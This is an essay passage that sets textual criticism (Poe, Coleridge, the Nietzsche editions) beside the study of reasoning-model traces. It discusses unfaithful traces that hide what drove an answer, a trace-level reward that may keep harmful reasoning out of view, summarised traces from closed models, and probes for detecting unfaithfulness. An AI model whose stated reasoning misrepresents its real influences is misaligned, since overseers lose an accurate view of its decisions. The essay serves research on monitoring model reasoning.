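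GPT-4, Claude and Llama all recovered more often when the number was wrong by 101 than when it was wrong by 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more explicit corrections and fewer silent ones, while Claude and Llama mainly made more silent ones.

In a further experiment, Yee and colleagues gave GPT-4 three kinds of error:

- a number miscopied from earlier in the text
- a new calculation with the wrong result
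- a wrong result that had already been used again further on

GPT-4 announced corrections most often for miscopied numbers and least often for errors it appeared to have already built on. The rate of silent corrections varied much less. Yee and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms produce announced and silent corrections. Their experiment supports this for GPT-4 but doesn't identify the mechanisms. A model could correct a copying error by rereading the original number, so a silent correction need not involve elaborate hidden reasoning.

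Arcuschin and colleagues looked for silent corrections in newer models and found them only on problems that the models had probably seen in training. In those cases the unnamed source may be a remembered solution.

### Shared errors and mixed descent

Medieval copyists also corrected mistakes without comment, which removed some of the evidence textual critics use to reconstruct the manuscripts' family tree.

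In an invented example, a lost account gives the length of a voyage as 14 days. Of its four surviving copies, A and B give 40 days, while C and D give 14. The shared mistake suggests that A and B descend from a common copy that already had it. The agreement between C and D is not evidence of a similar link, because each could have inherited the correct figure separately. Young's hints pointed to wrong answers for the same reason.

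Some shared errors are better evidence of a common ancestor than others. When two nearby lines end with the same word, a copyist's eye can jump from the first to the second and skip the text between them. Two copyists might do this independently, so such an omission is weak evidence. An error that any attentive reader would notice is also weak evidence, because somebody may have corrected it in a later copy. For example, if the account gives the dates of departure and arrival, a copyist could calculate the length of the journey, so a descendant of A might well have 14 days again.

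Copyists who work from two manuscripts cause a more serious problem. Suppose someone copies B but checks doubtful passages against C and takes some wordings from it. The new copy has no single parent and can share errors with both. Textual critics call this *contamination*. Conflicting groups of shared errors are a sign of it, but if the copyist took only correct readings from C, the only trace is that the new copy has fewer of B's mistakes than expected. In either case, a family tree that gives every copy one parent will be wrong.

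### Family trees of models

Language models also have ancestors, because developers often start from an existing model and train it further. Several groups have tried to reconstruct these relationships from what models write. *PhyloLM* (2024) measures how similar each pair of models' outputs are, then applies neighbour joining, a method from genetics that builds a tree from a table of distances. Of nine Mistral-family models with disclosed histories, five had no known descendants, and PhyloLM placed those five correctly. This result is encouraging but modest, because five models can form only 15 different trees if the position of the root is ignored.

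*LLM DNA* (2025) uses a similar approach on a larger scale. It builds its tree without release dates, yet the tree generally matches the real history, for instance by placing Llama 3 after Llama 2. The paper places the root at the tree's midpoint, which works best when all branches change at similar speeds. But it also reads the branch lengths as a sign that Qwen and Gemma changed faster than Llama, which would make the midpoint a less reliable choice.

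Trees built from model outputs are generally weak at showing the direction of descent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that PhyloLM's tree has no root and puts every model at the tip of a branch, even when one is the ancestor of another. The tree can show that two models are close relatives but not which came first. Textual critics can often tell which of two texts came first, because they judge which wording is the mistake and which is the original. PhyloLM's distances are calculated without any such judgement, and agreement on a correct answer counts the same as agreement on a strange one.

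These methods also assume that a model has one parent, which is often untrue. DeepSeek made its smaller reasoning models by training existing models from Alibaba and Meta on text written by R1. Each got its parameters from one ancestor and its way of reasoning from another. This is close to contamination, although none of these papers makes the comparison.

### Inherited phrases

Training on another model's traces affects how to read a single phrase. R1-Zero began to write "wait" without examples to imitate, but a smaller model trained on R1's traces has seen the word in thousands of them. When it writes "wait", it may be repeating a pattern that was useful to R1, whether or not anything in its own calculation has gone wrong. The same applies to longer habits, such as restating the question or ending with a check by a second method, so a reader may be wrong to credit any of these to the model's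 own judgement.

Inherited wording can still serve a function in a trace. Macar and colleagues found that an unmentioned hint made "Wait" less common, so the word's use depended on the problem at hand. A poet who uses an old formula may likewise mean it. Even when a phrase's origin is known, finding out what it does in a given trace requires an experiment such as resampling.

A common phrase is also poor evidence of descent. Two models may both write "let me check" because people write it. If both repeated the same unusual misspelling, or the same false claim in the same words, a shared source would be much more likely. The models could share a parent model, but one may instead have learned from the other's traces, or both from a third model or the same web page. Deciding between these explanations requires records of what each developer used for training.

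## What changes when a draft is written to be seen?

Writers usually keep their drafts private, while many reasoning models write traces that their users can read. Someone could object that a trace is therefore a kind of performance, and that methods for studying private papers don't apply to it.

But scholars have always dealt with published material as well as private papers. Some writers have published accounts of how they wrote a work, and a few have published the drafts. Critics have had to work out how far to believe both. Readers of reasoning traces face a similar problem.

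### Poe's account of "The Raven"

In *The Philosophy of Composition* (1846), Edgar Allan Poe explained how he had written "The Raven". He wanted to show that nothing in the poem came from "accident or intuition". His account goes roughly like this:

1. He settled on about a hundred lines, so that people could read the poem in one sitting.
2. He chose beauty as the effect he wanted, and sadness as the tone that suited it best.
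3. He decided to use a refrain, made it a single word, and wanted a long *o* and an *r* in it. "Nevermore" was the first word that occurred to him.
4. He needed a reason for the word to keep coming back. He thought of a creature that could speak but not reason, and considered a parrot before choosing a raven.
5. He decided that the most poetical subject was the death of a beautiful woman, so the raven would answer her bereaved lover.
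6. Only then did he begin to write, starting with the stanza that forms the climax.

A reasoning trace like this would look exemplary, because nearly every choice follows from an earlier one. But Levine and Levine (2009) write in their introduction to *The Philosophy of Composition* that no critic, historian or poet has ever believed Poe wrote the poem so systematically. They cite two people who knew him. George Graham, who had bought the essay for his magazine, called it a good specimen of Poe's habit of misleading readers. Susan Archer Talley Weiss said Poe had told her he wasn't serious. Graham was writing some thirty years later and Weiss was reporting a conversation, so neither is an ideal witness.

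Poe's other writings are better evidence. In 1844 he had already remarked that someone should write an essay like this, and argued that a writer should settle the intended effect before starting to write. He therefore had the theory before the poem's fame made it a convenient example, so he had a reason to fit the poem's history to the theory. In the same passage he also wrote that a finished work always differs vastly from its first conception, which is hard to reconcile with the six steps.

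Poe opens the essay by quoting a note from Charles Dickens, which he says is lying in front of him, about how William Godwin wrote the novel *Caleb Williams* backwards. Levine and Levine print the actual letter in their notes to the essay, and the wording is different. Dickens had added that Godwin then waited for months, trying to think of a way to account for what he had written. Poe leaves out the months, which makes Godwin's method look more orderly. He may have been quoting from memory, but that would contradict his claim that the letter was in front of him.

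Levine and Levine think Poe exaggerated on purpose, to correct the popular idea that poems come from pure inspiration. They still admire the essay as an explanation of how the poem works on a reader. In the terms researchers use for traces, the essay is plausible but not faithful.

### Coleridge's dream

Coleridge gave the opposite kind of account in the 1816 preface to *Kubla Khan*. He says that he fell asleep over a travel book and composed at least two hundred lines "without any sensation or consciousness of effort". He woke and began writing them down, but a visitor called him away. When he came back, he had forgotten nearly all the rest.

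Coleridge gave an earlier account in a note beneath the poem on the Crewe manuscript, the only known copy in his hand. The British Library owns the manuscript, and two of its curators (2015) date it between 1797 and 1804 and print the note.

| | Note on the manuscript | Preface of 1816 |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Fall of 1797 | Summer of 1797 |
| State | "a sort of Reverie" | About three hours of "profound sleep" |
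| Drug | Two grains of opium, for dysentery | A prescribed "anodyne", for a slight illness |
| Lost lines | "a good deal more" | Most of two or three hundred |
| Reason for the loss | None | A person on business from Porlock |

The sleep and the visitor appear only in the later account, which Coleridge wrote for publication, and that is a reason to trust them less. But the note isn't private either, because he wrote it on a neat copy he made for someone else to read.

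The manuscript also can't show how the poem began. It is a fair copy, so a first draft, which nobody has, may have come before it. It contains corrections and later revisions, but a poet can revise lines that came easily. The documents make the dream story less dramatic but don't disprove it. Coleridge had already concealed his debt to Friederike Brun, which also counts against him.

### When critics believe the writer

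Scholars have sometimes adopted such stories without noticing. Van Hulle quotes the critic Jerome McGann, who complained in 1983 that the study of Romantic literature suffered from "an uncritical absorption in Romanticism's own self-representations". McGann's example was criticism that followed Keats or Byron from promising but undeveloped ideas, through intermediate states, to some final wisdom. The poets had presented their own development as growth, and critics read it that way. So a teleological reading sometimes comes from the writer rather than from the critic's hindsight.

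Van Hulle thinks the warning applies to other periods as well. Beckett, for example, often suggested that he merely wrote down what a voice told him, but his manuscripts show him revising. Keats wrote that if poetry doesn't come as naturally as leaves to a tree, it had better not come at all, yet he was already revising "Ode to a Nightingale" in its first line. His remark was about how poetry ought to come, so it isn't false, but a critic would be wrong to take it as a description of how he worked.

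According to Johansson's *Ventures Towards an Authorial Avant-texte*, genetic critics still use these accounts, although their discipline established itself by looking elsewhere for its foundations. In practice, they ask when the writer gave the account, what the writer stood to gain from it, and which parts a document could contradict. A working draft of "The Raven" might show whether Poe began with the climax, but no draft could show whether "Nevermore" was the first word he thought of. Ian McEwan's note about Briony is better evidence than Poe's essay or Coleridge's preface because he wrote it while still deciding whose story to tell.

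### Ponge publishes his drafts

The French poet Francis Ponge published his drafts as books. Johansson compares three of these books. *Le Savon* (Soap, 1967) contains versions of a poem that Ponge had been trying to finish for 23 years, and he says in an appendix that he made many deliberate cuts. *La Fabrique du pré* (The Making of the Meadow, 1971) reproduces 91 dated manuscripts and typescripts of a poem about a meadow, with transcriptions and the version he had published seven years earlier. For his 1977 book about a poem on a fig, he promised to hold nothing back.

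The 1971 book leaves out some of the drafts, although it looks complete. Ponge said a few years later that he and his editor, Gaëtan Picon, had used only about two-thirds of them. Johansson suggests that they wanted to make the book less tedious, which seems likely enough. Because of the omissions, a critic who used the book to find the first appearance of an image could have got the date wrong, even though every page was genuine.

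For *La Réticence*, the Belgian novelist Jean-Philippe Toussaint chose four documents to show on his website. He also gave 2,700 leaves of drafts to a research group in Grenoble, which is putting them online by its own rules, so readers can compare his selection with the drafts he had to choose from.

It is harder to say whether Ponge wrote his drafts with readers in mind. The invitation that led to *La Fabrique du pré* came after he had finished the poem, so he didn't write the drafts for that book. But he had been publishing work in a draft-like form since 1952. In 1978 he said that he had torn up all his drafts when he was young, and had only gradually decided drafts were worth keeping. By the time he wrote about the meadow, he may well have expected someone to see his drafts.

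Even if Ponge wrote his drafts to be seen, he was still using them to write the poem. Harvey (2010), in *L'étal du pré*, describes the table and the meadow in Ponge's work as each being both a worktable and a display stand. A draft page or a reasoning trace can also serve both purposes.

### How a trace can be for display

Calling a trace a display can mean that the model learned a form of writing people use to explain things to readers, that training rewarded how its traces looked, or that someone edited the trace before showing it. These have different consequences, and DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) helps separate them because it describes R1's training in detail.

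R1-Zero picked up much of the form without example traces or any reward for it. In the middle of an algebra problem, an early version wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." People flag things for somebody else, but R1-Zero wasn't rewarded for informing anyone. The phrase most likely came from the human writing on which DeepSeek had trained the underlying model.

DeepSeek deliberately chose the style of R1's traces. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a more natural, conversational style. Another model then used these as examples to rewrite more traces, and people checked the results. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the motive mainly "product-driven", since users tend to find a trace more engaging when it reads like someone's own thoughts. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this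 style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and attributes the traces' vividness mostly to DeepSeek's own engineering.

DeepSeek also had a model write short traces for very simple sums. One of the examples it worked from begins, "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4." For traces used in a later stage of training, on questions outside mathematics and code, DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and an opening that considers what the user really needs. When R1 starts a trace by considering the user's situation, it is following this requested style, though it may still use what it writes there. DeepSeek found that these traces helped the model follow users' instructions, for example about format.

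### What the reward covered

DeepSeek calculated R1's reward for not mixing languages as a simple fraction:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

DeepSeek added a reward for writing the trace in the language of the question to the reward for a correct answer. The language reward is the share of the trace's words in that language, so if the question is in English and 180 of the trace's 200 words are too, the reward is 0.9. This made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer traces they can read.

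The language reward doesn't depend on what the trace is about. DeepSeek also used two other rewards for general requests. The helpfulness reward was based only on the final response, because DeepSeek wanted to avoid "interference with the underlying reasoning process". The harmlessness reward also depended on the content of the trace.

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the model refuses in two attempts, but in one of them the trace first works through the dangerous details. A reward that covers the trace can give that attempt a lower score, even though the user gets the same refusal. This is reasonable if users can read the traces. But it also makes the absence of harmful material from R1's traces weaker evidence of what the model would do. The effect may be small, because DeepSeek used these two rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

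Other companies may have made different choices, and outsiders can't check when the training method is private, as it is for OpenAI's o1. To draw conclusions from what a trace omits, a reader needs to know whether the developer rewarded the model for omitting it.

Editing differs from both of these because it happens after the model has written the trace. For example, some companies show users a summary in place of the trace. Ponge's missing drafts still existed, and he could have published them later. When a reward has shaped the trace, no fuller version exists, because the training has changed what the model writes.

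The worked solution that R1 gives after its trace is also a kind of edited account. For the early training examples, DeepSeek had another model turn each trace into a clean solution, with instructions to show the key steps and add no new reasoning. R1 learned from these examples, so a user who reads only the solution will usually see tidy steps to the answer without the wrong turns, much as Poe's readers did.

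### Relevant but not cooperative

Boppana and colleagues think that many problems with traces come from too little attention to the reader. They use a theory of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice published in 1975. Grice argued that people who are cooperating in a conversation follow certain maxims:

- *relation*: say what is relevant
- *quality*: say what you have evidence for
- *quantity*: say as much as the listener needs, and no more
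- *manner*: be clear

Most reasoning models learn from a reward for the right answer. Boppana and colleagues argue that this usually favours relevance and quality, because a trace that wanders off topic or contains false statements is less likely to lead to the right answer. The reward does little for quantity or manner. A model can earn full reward with a trace that is far too long or leaves out the fact that the answer is already settled. A person or program reading the trace may assume that the writer is cooperating, and so take a question as open because it is written that way.

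This would explain why traces are mostly on topic but a poor guide to when the model reached its answer. It also fits with Parekh and Goyal's result. They trained models to write less after the commitment point, which suggests that reasoning models don't have to produce the extra text.

The claim about quality is less certain, because Kambhampati and colleagues' small maze-solving models could find correct paths without accurate steps. 

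Boppana and colleagues also note that R1's reward was more complicated than a score for the right answer, and that their argument applies less to cases where a model settles on an answer and then makes up reasons for it.

If they are right, R1 keeps writing because its reward didn't depend on what a reader would learn, not because anyone rewarded it for looking thoughtful to an audience.

### A stated taste and a tested one

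Critics compare Poe's theory with what he did. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, did something similar with R1's opinions about literature. He asked the model to rate 30 short texts, from the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* to anonymous forum posts, then read the traces to see what it appeared to value. In the traces, R1 favoured deliberate craft, depth and a distinctive voice over mere correctness, and often praised good texts for their precise vocabulary.

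To test this, Moëll took passages by Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell and made each one worse in six ways. In the vocabulary version of *Beloved*, "spiteful" became "mean" and "venom" became "anger". R1 rated every version in five runs, and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, rated them once.

| Change to the passage | Average points lost, R1 | Average points lost, QwQ |
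|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Less imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Flatter rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

The ratings are out of ten. For R1, simplifying the sentences lowered the rating nearly seven times as much as simplifying the words praised in the traces. Voice mattered much more for some authors than for others. Making it generic lowered Woolf's rating by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4, although voice was treated in the traces as a general virtue.

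Moëll concludes that the model's stated reasons don't fully match its ratings. This is probably true, but the evidence on vocabulary has some gaps. Replacing a few words is a smaller change than rewriting every sentence, so it might be expected to lower the rating less. Praising a writer's vocabulary also isn't the same as saying that the rating depends on it. And there were no human readers for comparison, so people who praise precise words might show the same mismatch.

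The model may also have recognised the passages. In the first part of the study, it named the author or work in its traces for six of the 30 texts, including four of the five literary ones. If R1 knew it was reading *Beloved*, it might have given a high rating even with a few words changed. Moëll doubts that this explains everything, because the ratings fell sharply when he made all the changes together. But those changes turned the opening into "The house was bad. It had bad feelings", which is much harder to recognise. The large drop in ratings from simpler sentences is better evidence for his view, provided those versions were still recognisable.

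To test whether recognition affected the scores, Moëll wrote new passages in the style of the five literary authors. The imitations averaged 7.8 and the originals 9.3. He points out that the imitations really were worse, so the difference doesn't show how much fame affected the scores.

Display could explain part of the mismatch. Published reviews often praise precise and evocative prose, and a model that has read many of them can produce that praise whether or not it affects the rating. But Moëll didn't test where the phrases came from, and a model could also misdescribe its ratings for reasons unrelated to reviews.

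### Misleading without an audience

Private papers can mislead too. Tennyson wasn't trying to deceive anyone with his upside-down notebook, but the order of its pages is still misleading.

The maze experiments are the clearest example for traces. Those models didn't learn from explanations written for people, and nobody rewarded them for a pleasant style or tidied up their output, yet their traces were still unreliable. So a trace can misdescribe how the model found its answer even if it wasn't written to be seen. This can happen whenever the model can get the right answer without the trace being true.

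Being written for display explains much of the surface of R1's traces, such as the "I", the single language and the short, chatty paragraphs, so these features are weak evidence of what the model was doing. Display matters less for evidence that doesn't depend on believing what the text says. David Troch knew that researchers were logging his work, but the log is still good evidence of the order in which he wrote. Similarly, if a sentence in a trace is there only because it sounds thoughtful, resampling without it should hardly change the answer.

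Resampling helps less when training has removed what researchers are looking for. If a reward has taught a model not to write a certain kind of thought, researchers may restart the trace a hundred times and never see one. They would do better to compare the model with a version saved before that reward was introduced, or to look at the model's internal activity.

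## What else must a reader have besides the trace?

A reader also needs an earlier version of the model and a record of its internal activity, since nobody can reconstruct either from the trace alone. Manuscript scholars depend on surrounding material too. For example, readers can badly misunderstand the notebooks of the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche when an editor keeps the words and discards their context.

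### A book that Nietzsche did not write

Nietzsche's mental collapse in January 1889 ended his work. Foucault and Deleuze (1967), in *General Introduction*, estimate that his notebooks contain at least three times as much text as the books he published. His sister, Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche, took control of the notebooks, and in 1901 her archive published *The Will to Power*. Three editors, including Peter Gast, a friend who had copied out manuscripts for Nietzsche, chose and arranged its 483 passages from his notes. Nietzsche had dropped his plans for a book with that title, but many readers took this one for his great systematic work.

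Paolo D'Iorio, in *Les volontés de puissance* (1996), counts at least five versions of *The Will to Power*, the longest with 2,397 passages. Martin Heidegger said that every word in the book was Nietzsche's, although Nietzsche had never conceived it in that form. D'Iorio considers even this too generous. The editors of the 1906 version divided one long note into sixteen pieces and scattered them across the book's four parts. They also printed passages that Nietzsche had copied from Tolstoy as his own. Förster-Nietzsche left out only the two Tolstoy extracts in which her brother had named his source.

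In 1962 Gilles Deleuze based part of his account of the will to power on the published version of a note, which attributes an "inner will" to force. The manuscript has *innere Welt*, "inner world". D'Iorio treats the difference as a misreading, but he also cites the scholar Wolfgang Müller-Lauter, who finds the handwriting clear and thinks Gast changed the word on purpose. In 1967 Deleuze co-wrote the introduction that calls *The Will to Power* an arbitrary selection.

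Heidegger gave great weight to another note, partly because it had the heading "Recapitulation", which Gast had added. Otto Weiss said so in his notes to the 1911 edition, which Heidegger owned. A record of editorial changes therefore helps only readers who consult it, and some later reprints left out Weiss's notes.

### Letting readers check the editor

In 1961 Giorgio Colli and Mazzino Montinari began a new edition of Nietzsche from the manuscripts. They dropped the thematic arrangement and printed his notes in chronological order. Nietzsche sometimes reopened an old notebook to add something, but Foucault and Deleuze explain that scholars can date each notebook as a whole to a particular period.

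This edition also separated notes from their surroundings, because it printed a note as a "fragment" only if the editors didn't class it as a draft of something later. Röllin and Stockmar, in *Aber ich notire mich, für mich*, show the effect on one page of an 1887 notebook. Nietzsche had crossed out most of the page because he had copied those notes into another notebook, not because he had rejected them. The edition printed only the few lines he hadn't crossed out, which mention a "last desirability". By chance, the fragment printed just before them also mentions "desirabilities", so an attentive reader might take one as continuing the other, though they are five pages apart in the notebook.

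Since 2001 a further series of the edition has published the late notebooks again, as photographs with exact transcriptions. Each transcription keeps the words where they stand on the page, includes the deletions, and distinguishes pencil from the different inks. Röllin and Stockmar concede that any printed version of handwriting is still a kind of translation. The photographs therefore matter because readers can check the editors' decisions against them.

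In a chapter of the collection by Katajamäki and Pulkkinen, D'Iorio describes his own genetic edition of *The Wanderer and His Shadow*, which Nietzsche wrote in 1879. Nietzsche scribbled most of the book in six pocket jotters on walks around St. Moritz, reworked the notes in larger notebooks, and had Gast make a copy for the printer. He then cut Gast's copy into pieces and rearranged them. So an author, not only an editor, may reorder notes, and a reader can tell who moved them only from the documents.

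The edition links each of the book's 350 aphorisms to its earlier states. The first began as a single invented word, *Freischeinlichkeit*, which combines the German words for freedom and verisimilitude. In his next notebook, Nietzsche expanded it into a sentence about the semblance of truth and the semblance of freedom. When Gast copied that sentence, he mistakenly wrote *beide* for *beiden*. The exact transcription keeps the error, while a separate reading text corrects it and lists the correction, so readers can tell what was on the page from what the editor thinks should be there. D'Iorio adds that none of these tools can show why Nietzsche moved from one version to the next. To explain that, a scholar has to make an argument in prose.

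Editors also make mistakes, and they need to record them. Scholars have found about 6,600 errors in the Colli and Montinari edition. D'Iorio, in *La edición crítica digital de las obras y la correspondencia de Nietzsche*, explains that his digital version highlights each corrected passage and shows the old reading when a reader clicks on it. The paperback corrected only some of the errors, with no stated rule for choosing them. A 2009 English translation based on the paperback therefore refers to the "primal single being" where Nietzsche's manuscript refers to the truth of that being. Corrections can also be wrong. The editors changed "unphilosophical" to "unphilological" in one note and later changed it back. Anyone who had quoted the note in between would need a record of both changes.

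### What users of the leading models see

People who use the leading commercial models generally receive nothing close to an exact transcript of the model's reasoning. Anthropic tells developers that the reasoning text from its Claude models is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". Many of these models return an empty field by default instead, and the customer pays the same either way. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary with an encrypted copy of the original.

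OpenAI stated in its developer guide in April 2026 that it did not expose raw reasoning tokens but would supply a summary on request. That statement predates GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI now recommends for most reasoning work. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes returned no summary even when one was requested, particularly if the request included tools, according to a reply that appears to come from OpenAI's staff in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*. A missing summary is therefore not evidence that the model didn't reason.

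Full traces are available mainly from models that anyone can download and run. *what is reasoning* (August 2026) shows that OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss writes readable working before its answer. The developer who wrote it presumes that a simple model redacts and summarises the text from closed models. A file labelled as reasoning could contain either a full trace or a redacted summary. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* describes software that puts reasoning text from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and others under one field name.

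No published study appears to compare these summaries with the raw traces they replace, so what they leave out has to be partly inferred. In an invented example, an office assistant model has to choose between two caterers, Alder and Birch. In its trace, the model compares prices, settles on Alder three times, and then writes, "Wait, Birch can deliver by noon." It recommends Birch. An accurate summary might be that the model compared the caterers on price and delivery and chose Birch. A reader of the summary would not learn that Alder had been ahead, or that delivery came up only at the end.

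A summary could also omit an influence that the trace mentioned. Young found that traces mentioned a planted hint about three times as often as final answers did. Final answers, like summaries, are shorter texts for a user, and a passing mention of a hint is easy to cut from either.

The summary also has a different writer. Like Gast's copy, it may contain mistakes that weren't in the original, and a reader who has only the summary can't tell whether a mistake is the summariser's or the model's. Counting how often "wait" appears in summaries would measure the summariser's habits at least as much as the model's. The reader can't resample from a chosen sentence in the summary, because the model didn't write that sentence while working.

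### How much text counts as one step?

A reader who has the raw text must still decide how to divide it. Editors have the same difficulty deciding what counts as a "version". In 1971 the German scholar Siegfried Scheibe defined versions as realisations of a work that differ from one another, so changing one comma produces a new version. Dirk Van Hulle, in another chapter of Katajamäki and Pulkkinen's collection, accepts the definition in theory but finds it of little use in practice. Under Scheibe's definition, every key press in a keystroke log would produce a new version.

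Van Hulle's test case is a short story by the Dutch novelist Ronald Giphart, who wrote it using a program that could finish his sentences, with logging software running. Giphart began in the past tense. Partway through, he switched to the present tense, finished the paragraph, and then went back and changed all the earlier verbs. This could count as one new version of the story or as a new version of every sentence he altered.

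Van Hulle answers that scholars should always state the size of the unit. For Giphart he uses the sentence. A sentence version lasts until the writer leaves that sentence for another part of the text, and the next version begins when the writer comes back to change it. He admits this is a convention. A unit as small as the word can be more useful for James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, where Joyce turned Byron's "Roll on, thou deep and darkblue ocean" into "Rolando's deepen darblun Ossian".

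Researchers have to divide a trace into steps, even though it has no earlier states to separate. Bigelow and colleagues used tokens, Bogdan and colleagues used sentences, and Du and colleagues divided their mathematics traces into paragraphs, in effect at blank lines. Van Hulle's problem affects their results, though none of them discusses it.

Parekh and Goyal's measure of performative reasoning is easy to test. In the earlier invented example, a trace of eleven steps with its commitment point at step 4 was 70% performative. If the model had written the same words but combined the last seven steps into two paragraphs, the trace would have six steps, two of them after step 4, and the performative share would be 2 ÷ 5, or 40%.

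Blank lines are partly a matter of style. DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs in some of the traces it used to train R1, so R1's step counts may reflect that request as well as its reasoning. Two models could differ in their share of consequential steps simply because one starts new paragraphs more often. Researchers can reduce this risk by stating their unit and repeating the count with another unit. Counting tokens after the commitment point would remove most of paragraphing's effect on the performative share, though they would still have to choose where to force answers.

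### A dossier for one trace

Besides manuscripts, D'Iorio's genetic dossier includes letters to the publisher, books the author consulted while writing, and contracts or receipts that help to date the work. There seems to be no published equivalent for reasoning traces. The table adapts the idea to the two caterers, and all of its contents are invented.

| Item | What it contains here | Inference it permits |
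|---|---|---|
| Prompt and system instructions | A request to book lunch, and the employer's standing instruction to favour suppliers on a partner list that includes Birch | The partner list could have influenced the choice |
| Model version | The exact name and release date | The findings apply to this model, and others can repeat the tests on it |
| Sampling settings | A temperature of 1 | Reruns at this setting estimate how often the model would make the same choice |
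| Raw text | 24 sentences; delivery first appears in sentence 19, and the partner list never appears | The order of writing, and the absence of any stated reliance on the list |
| Tool results | Web pages on which both caterers promise delivery by noon | The stated reason does not favour Birch over Alder |
| Repeated samples from the start | Birch in 88 of 100 runs with the partner instruction and 41 of 100 without it | The instruction made Birch more likely |
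| Repeated samples from inside the trace | Birch in 86 of 100 runs from just before sentence 19 and 90 of 100 from just after | The remark about delivery changed little |
| Internal measurements | A probe that predicts Birch from sentence 2 onwards | The choice was predictable well before the stated reason appeared |

A reader with only the trace would probably conclude that delivery had decided the matter. The tool results give the first reason to doubt this. They are better evidence than Coleridge's library loans, because software placed these pages in the text the model was processing, but they don't show that the model used the pages.

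The system instructions are the text that a company places before the user's request, and the user may never see them. Here they supply a possible cause, but the reruns are needed to show that it had any effect. With 100 runs in each group, a gap of 47 points is far larger than chance would normally produce, whereas the four-point gap around sentence 19 could easily be noise. Before dismissing the remark about delivery, the reader should also check how many of the runs started before sentence 19 repeated it.

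A reader needs the sampling settings because they change these counts. *Temperature* controls how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens. If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 squares both, giving 0.64 and 0.04, or 94% and 6% after rescaling. An alternative that appeared in 20 of 100 runs would then appear in about six. A reader who doesn't know the setting could mistake this drop for a change in the model.

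An outsider using a closed model can gather only part of this evidence. Anyone who controls the instructions can still compare answers with and without the partner instruction, since this needs only final answers. The test of sentence 19 isn't possible without the raw text. Other restrictions rule out related experiments. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, developers can't switch off thinking in Claude Fable 5.1, so they can't compare its answers with and without reasoning. Anthropic also says that, for some accounts, its software rejects a request that keeps an earlier block of reasoning but changes the instructions or messages before it. Macar and colleagues made a similar change when they copied the opening of a trace into a prompt without the hint.

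### Reading internal activity beside the text

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to make internal measurements readable by expressing them in words. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, 36 in one of the two small models they used. They translate the activity at each layer with a tool called the *Jacobian lens*, which rests on this average:

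J(ℓ) = average over *t* of Σ ∂*h*(L, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), summed over *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the activity at layer ℓ and token *t*, and L is the last layer. The formula measures how much a small change at one layer would alter the last layer's activity at that token and later ones. Because the last layer determines which tokens are probable, the lens can show which words the activity at an earlier layer makes the model more likely to write.

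The method has four stages:

1. A model reads a question and a finished trace, and the researchers record its activity at the ends of sentences and clauses.
2. They divide the trace into five equal phases and average the activity in each phase and layer.
3. They compare faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question and find the words that best mark the difference. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" turned out to be associated with faithful traces.
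4. They train a simple classifier on how strongly a trace's activity matches those words, and on how the match changes across phases and layers.

They also converted the visible words of each phase into the same form as the internal activity and compared the two. On one set of questions, the words and the activity followed more similar paths in faithful traces, especially towards the end.

Across five sets of questions, the classifier's average accuracy was 0.749 with one model and 0.737 with the other. These figures give equal weight to faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing would score 0.5. Language models that judged the text alone averaged 0.58 and 0.50. They were small models with their reasoning switched off, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a careful reader could do.

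The title presents the work as an account of the model's computation, but other models wrote most of the traces. The recorded activity therefore shows how a second model responds to the text, and can't reveal an influence that left no sign in the question or the trace. In the largest set of traces, the labels also depended on the text, since a trace counted as faithful if it acknowledged a misleading hint. The method may still help detect suspicious traces. For the caterers, its results would be weaker evidence than those from a probe on the model that made the choice.

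The choice of unit also affects this method. Every trace has five phases, so each phase of a long trace covers more text, and averaging over it hides short-lived changes. Features that track change worked best on short traces, while features that record where a match occurs did better on medium-length ones. A dossier entry for internal measurements should therefore give the size of the unit and name the model whose activity the researchers recorded.
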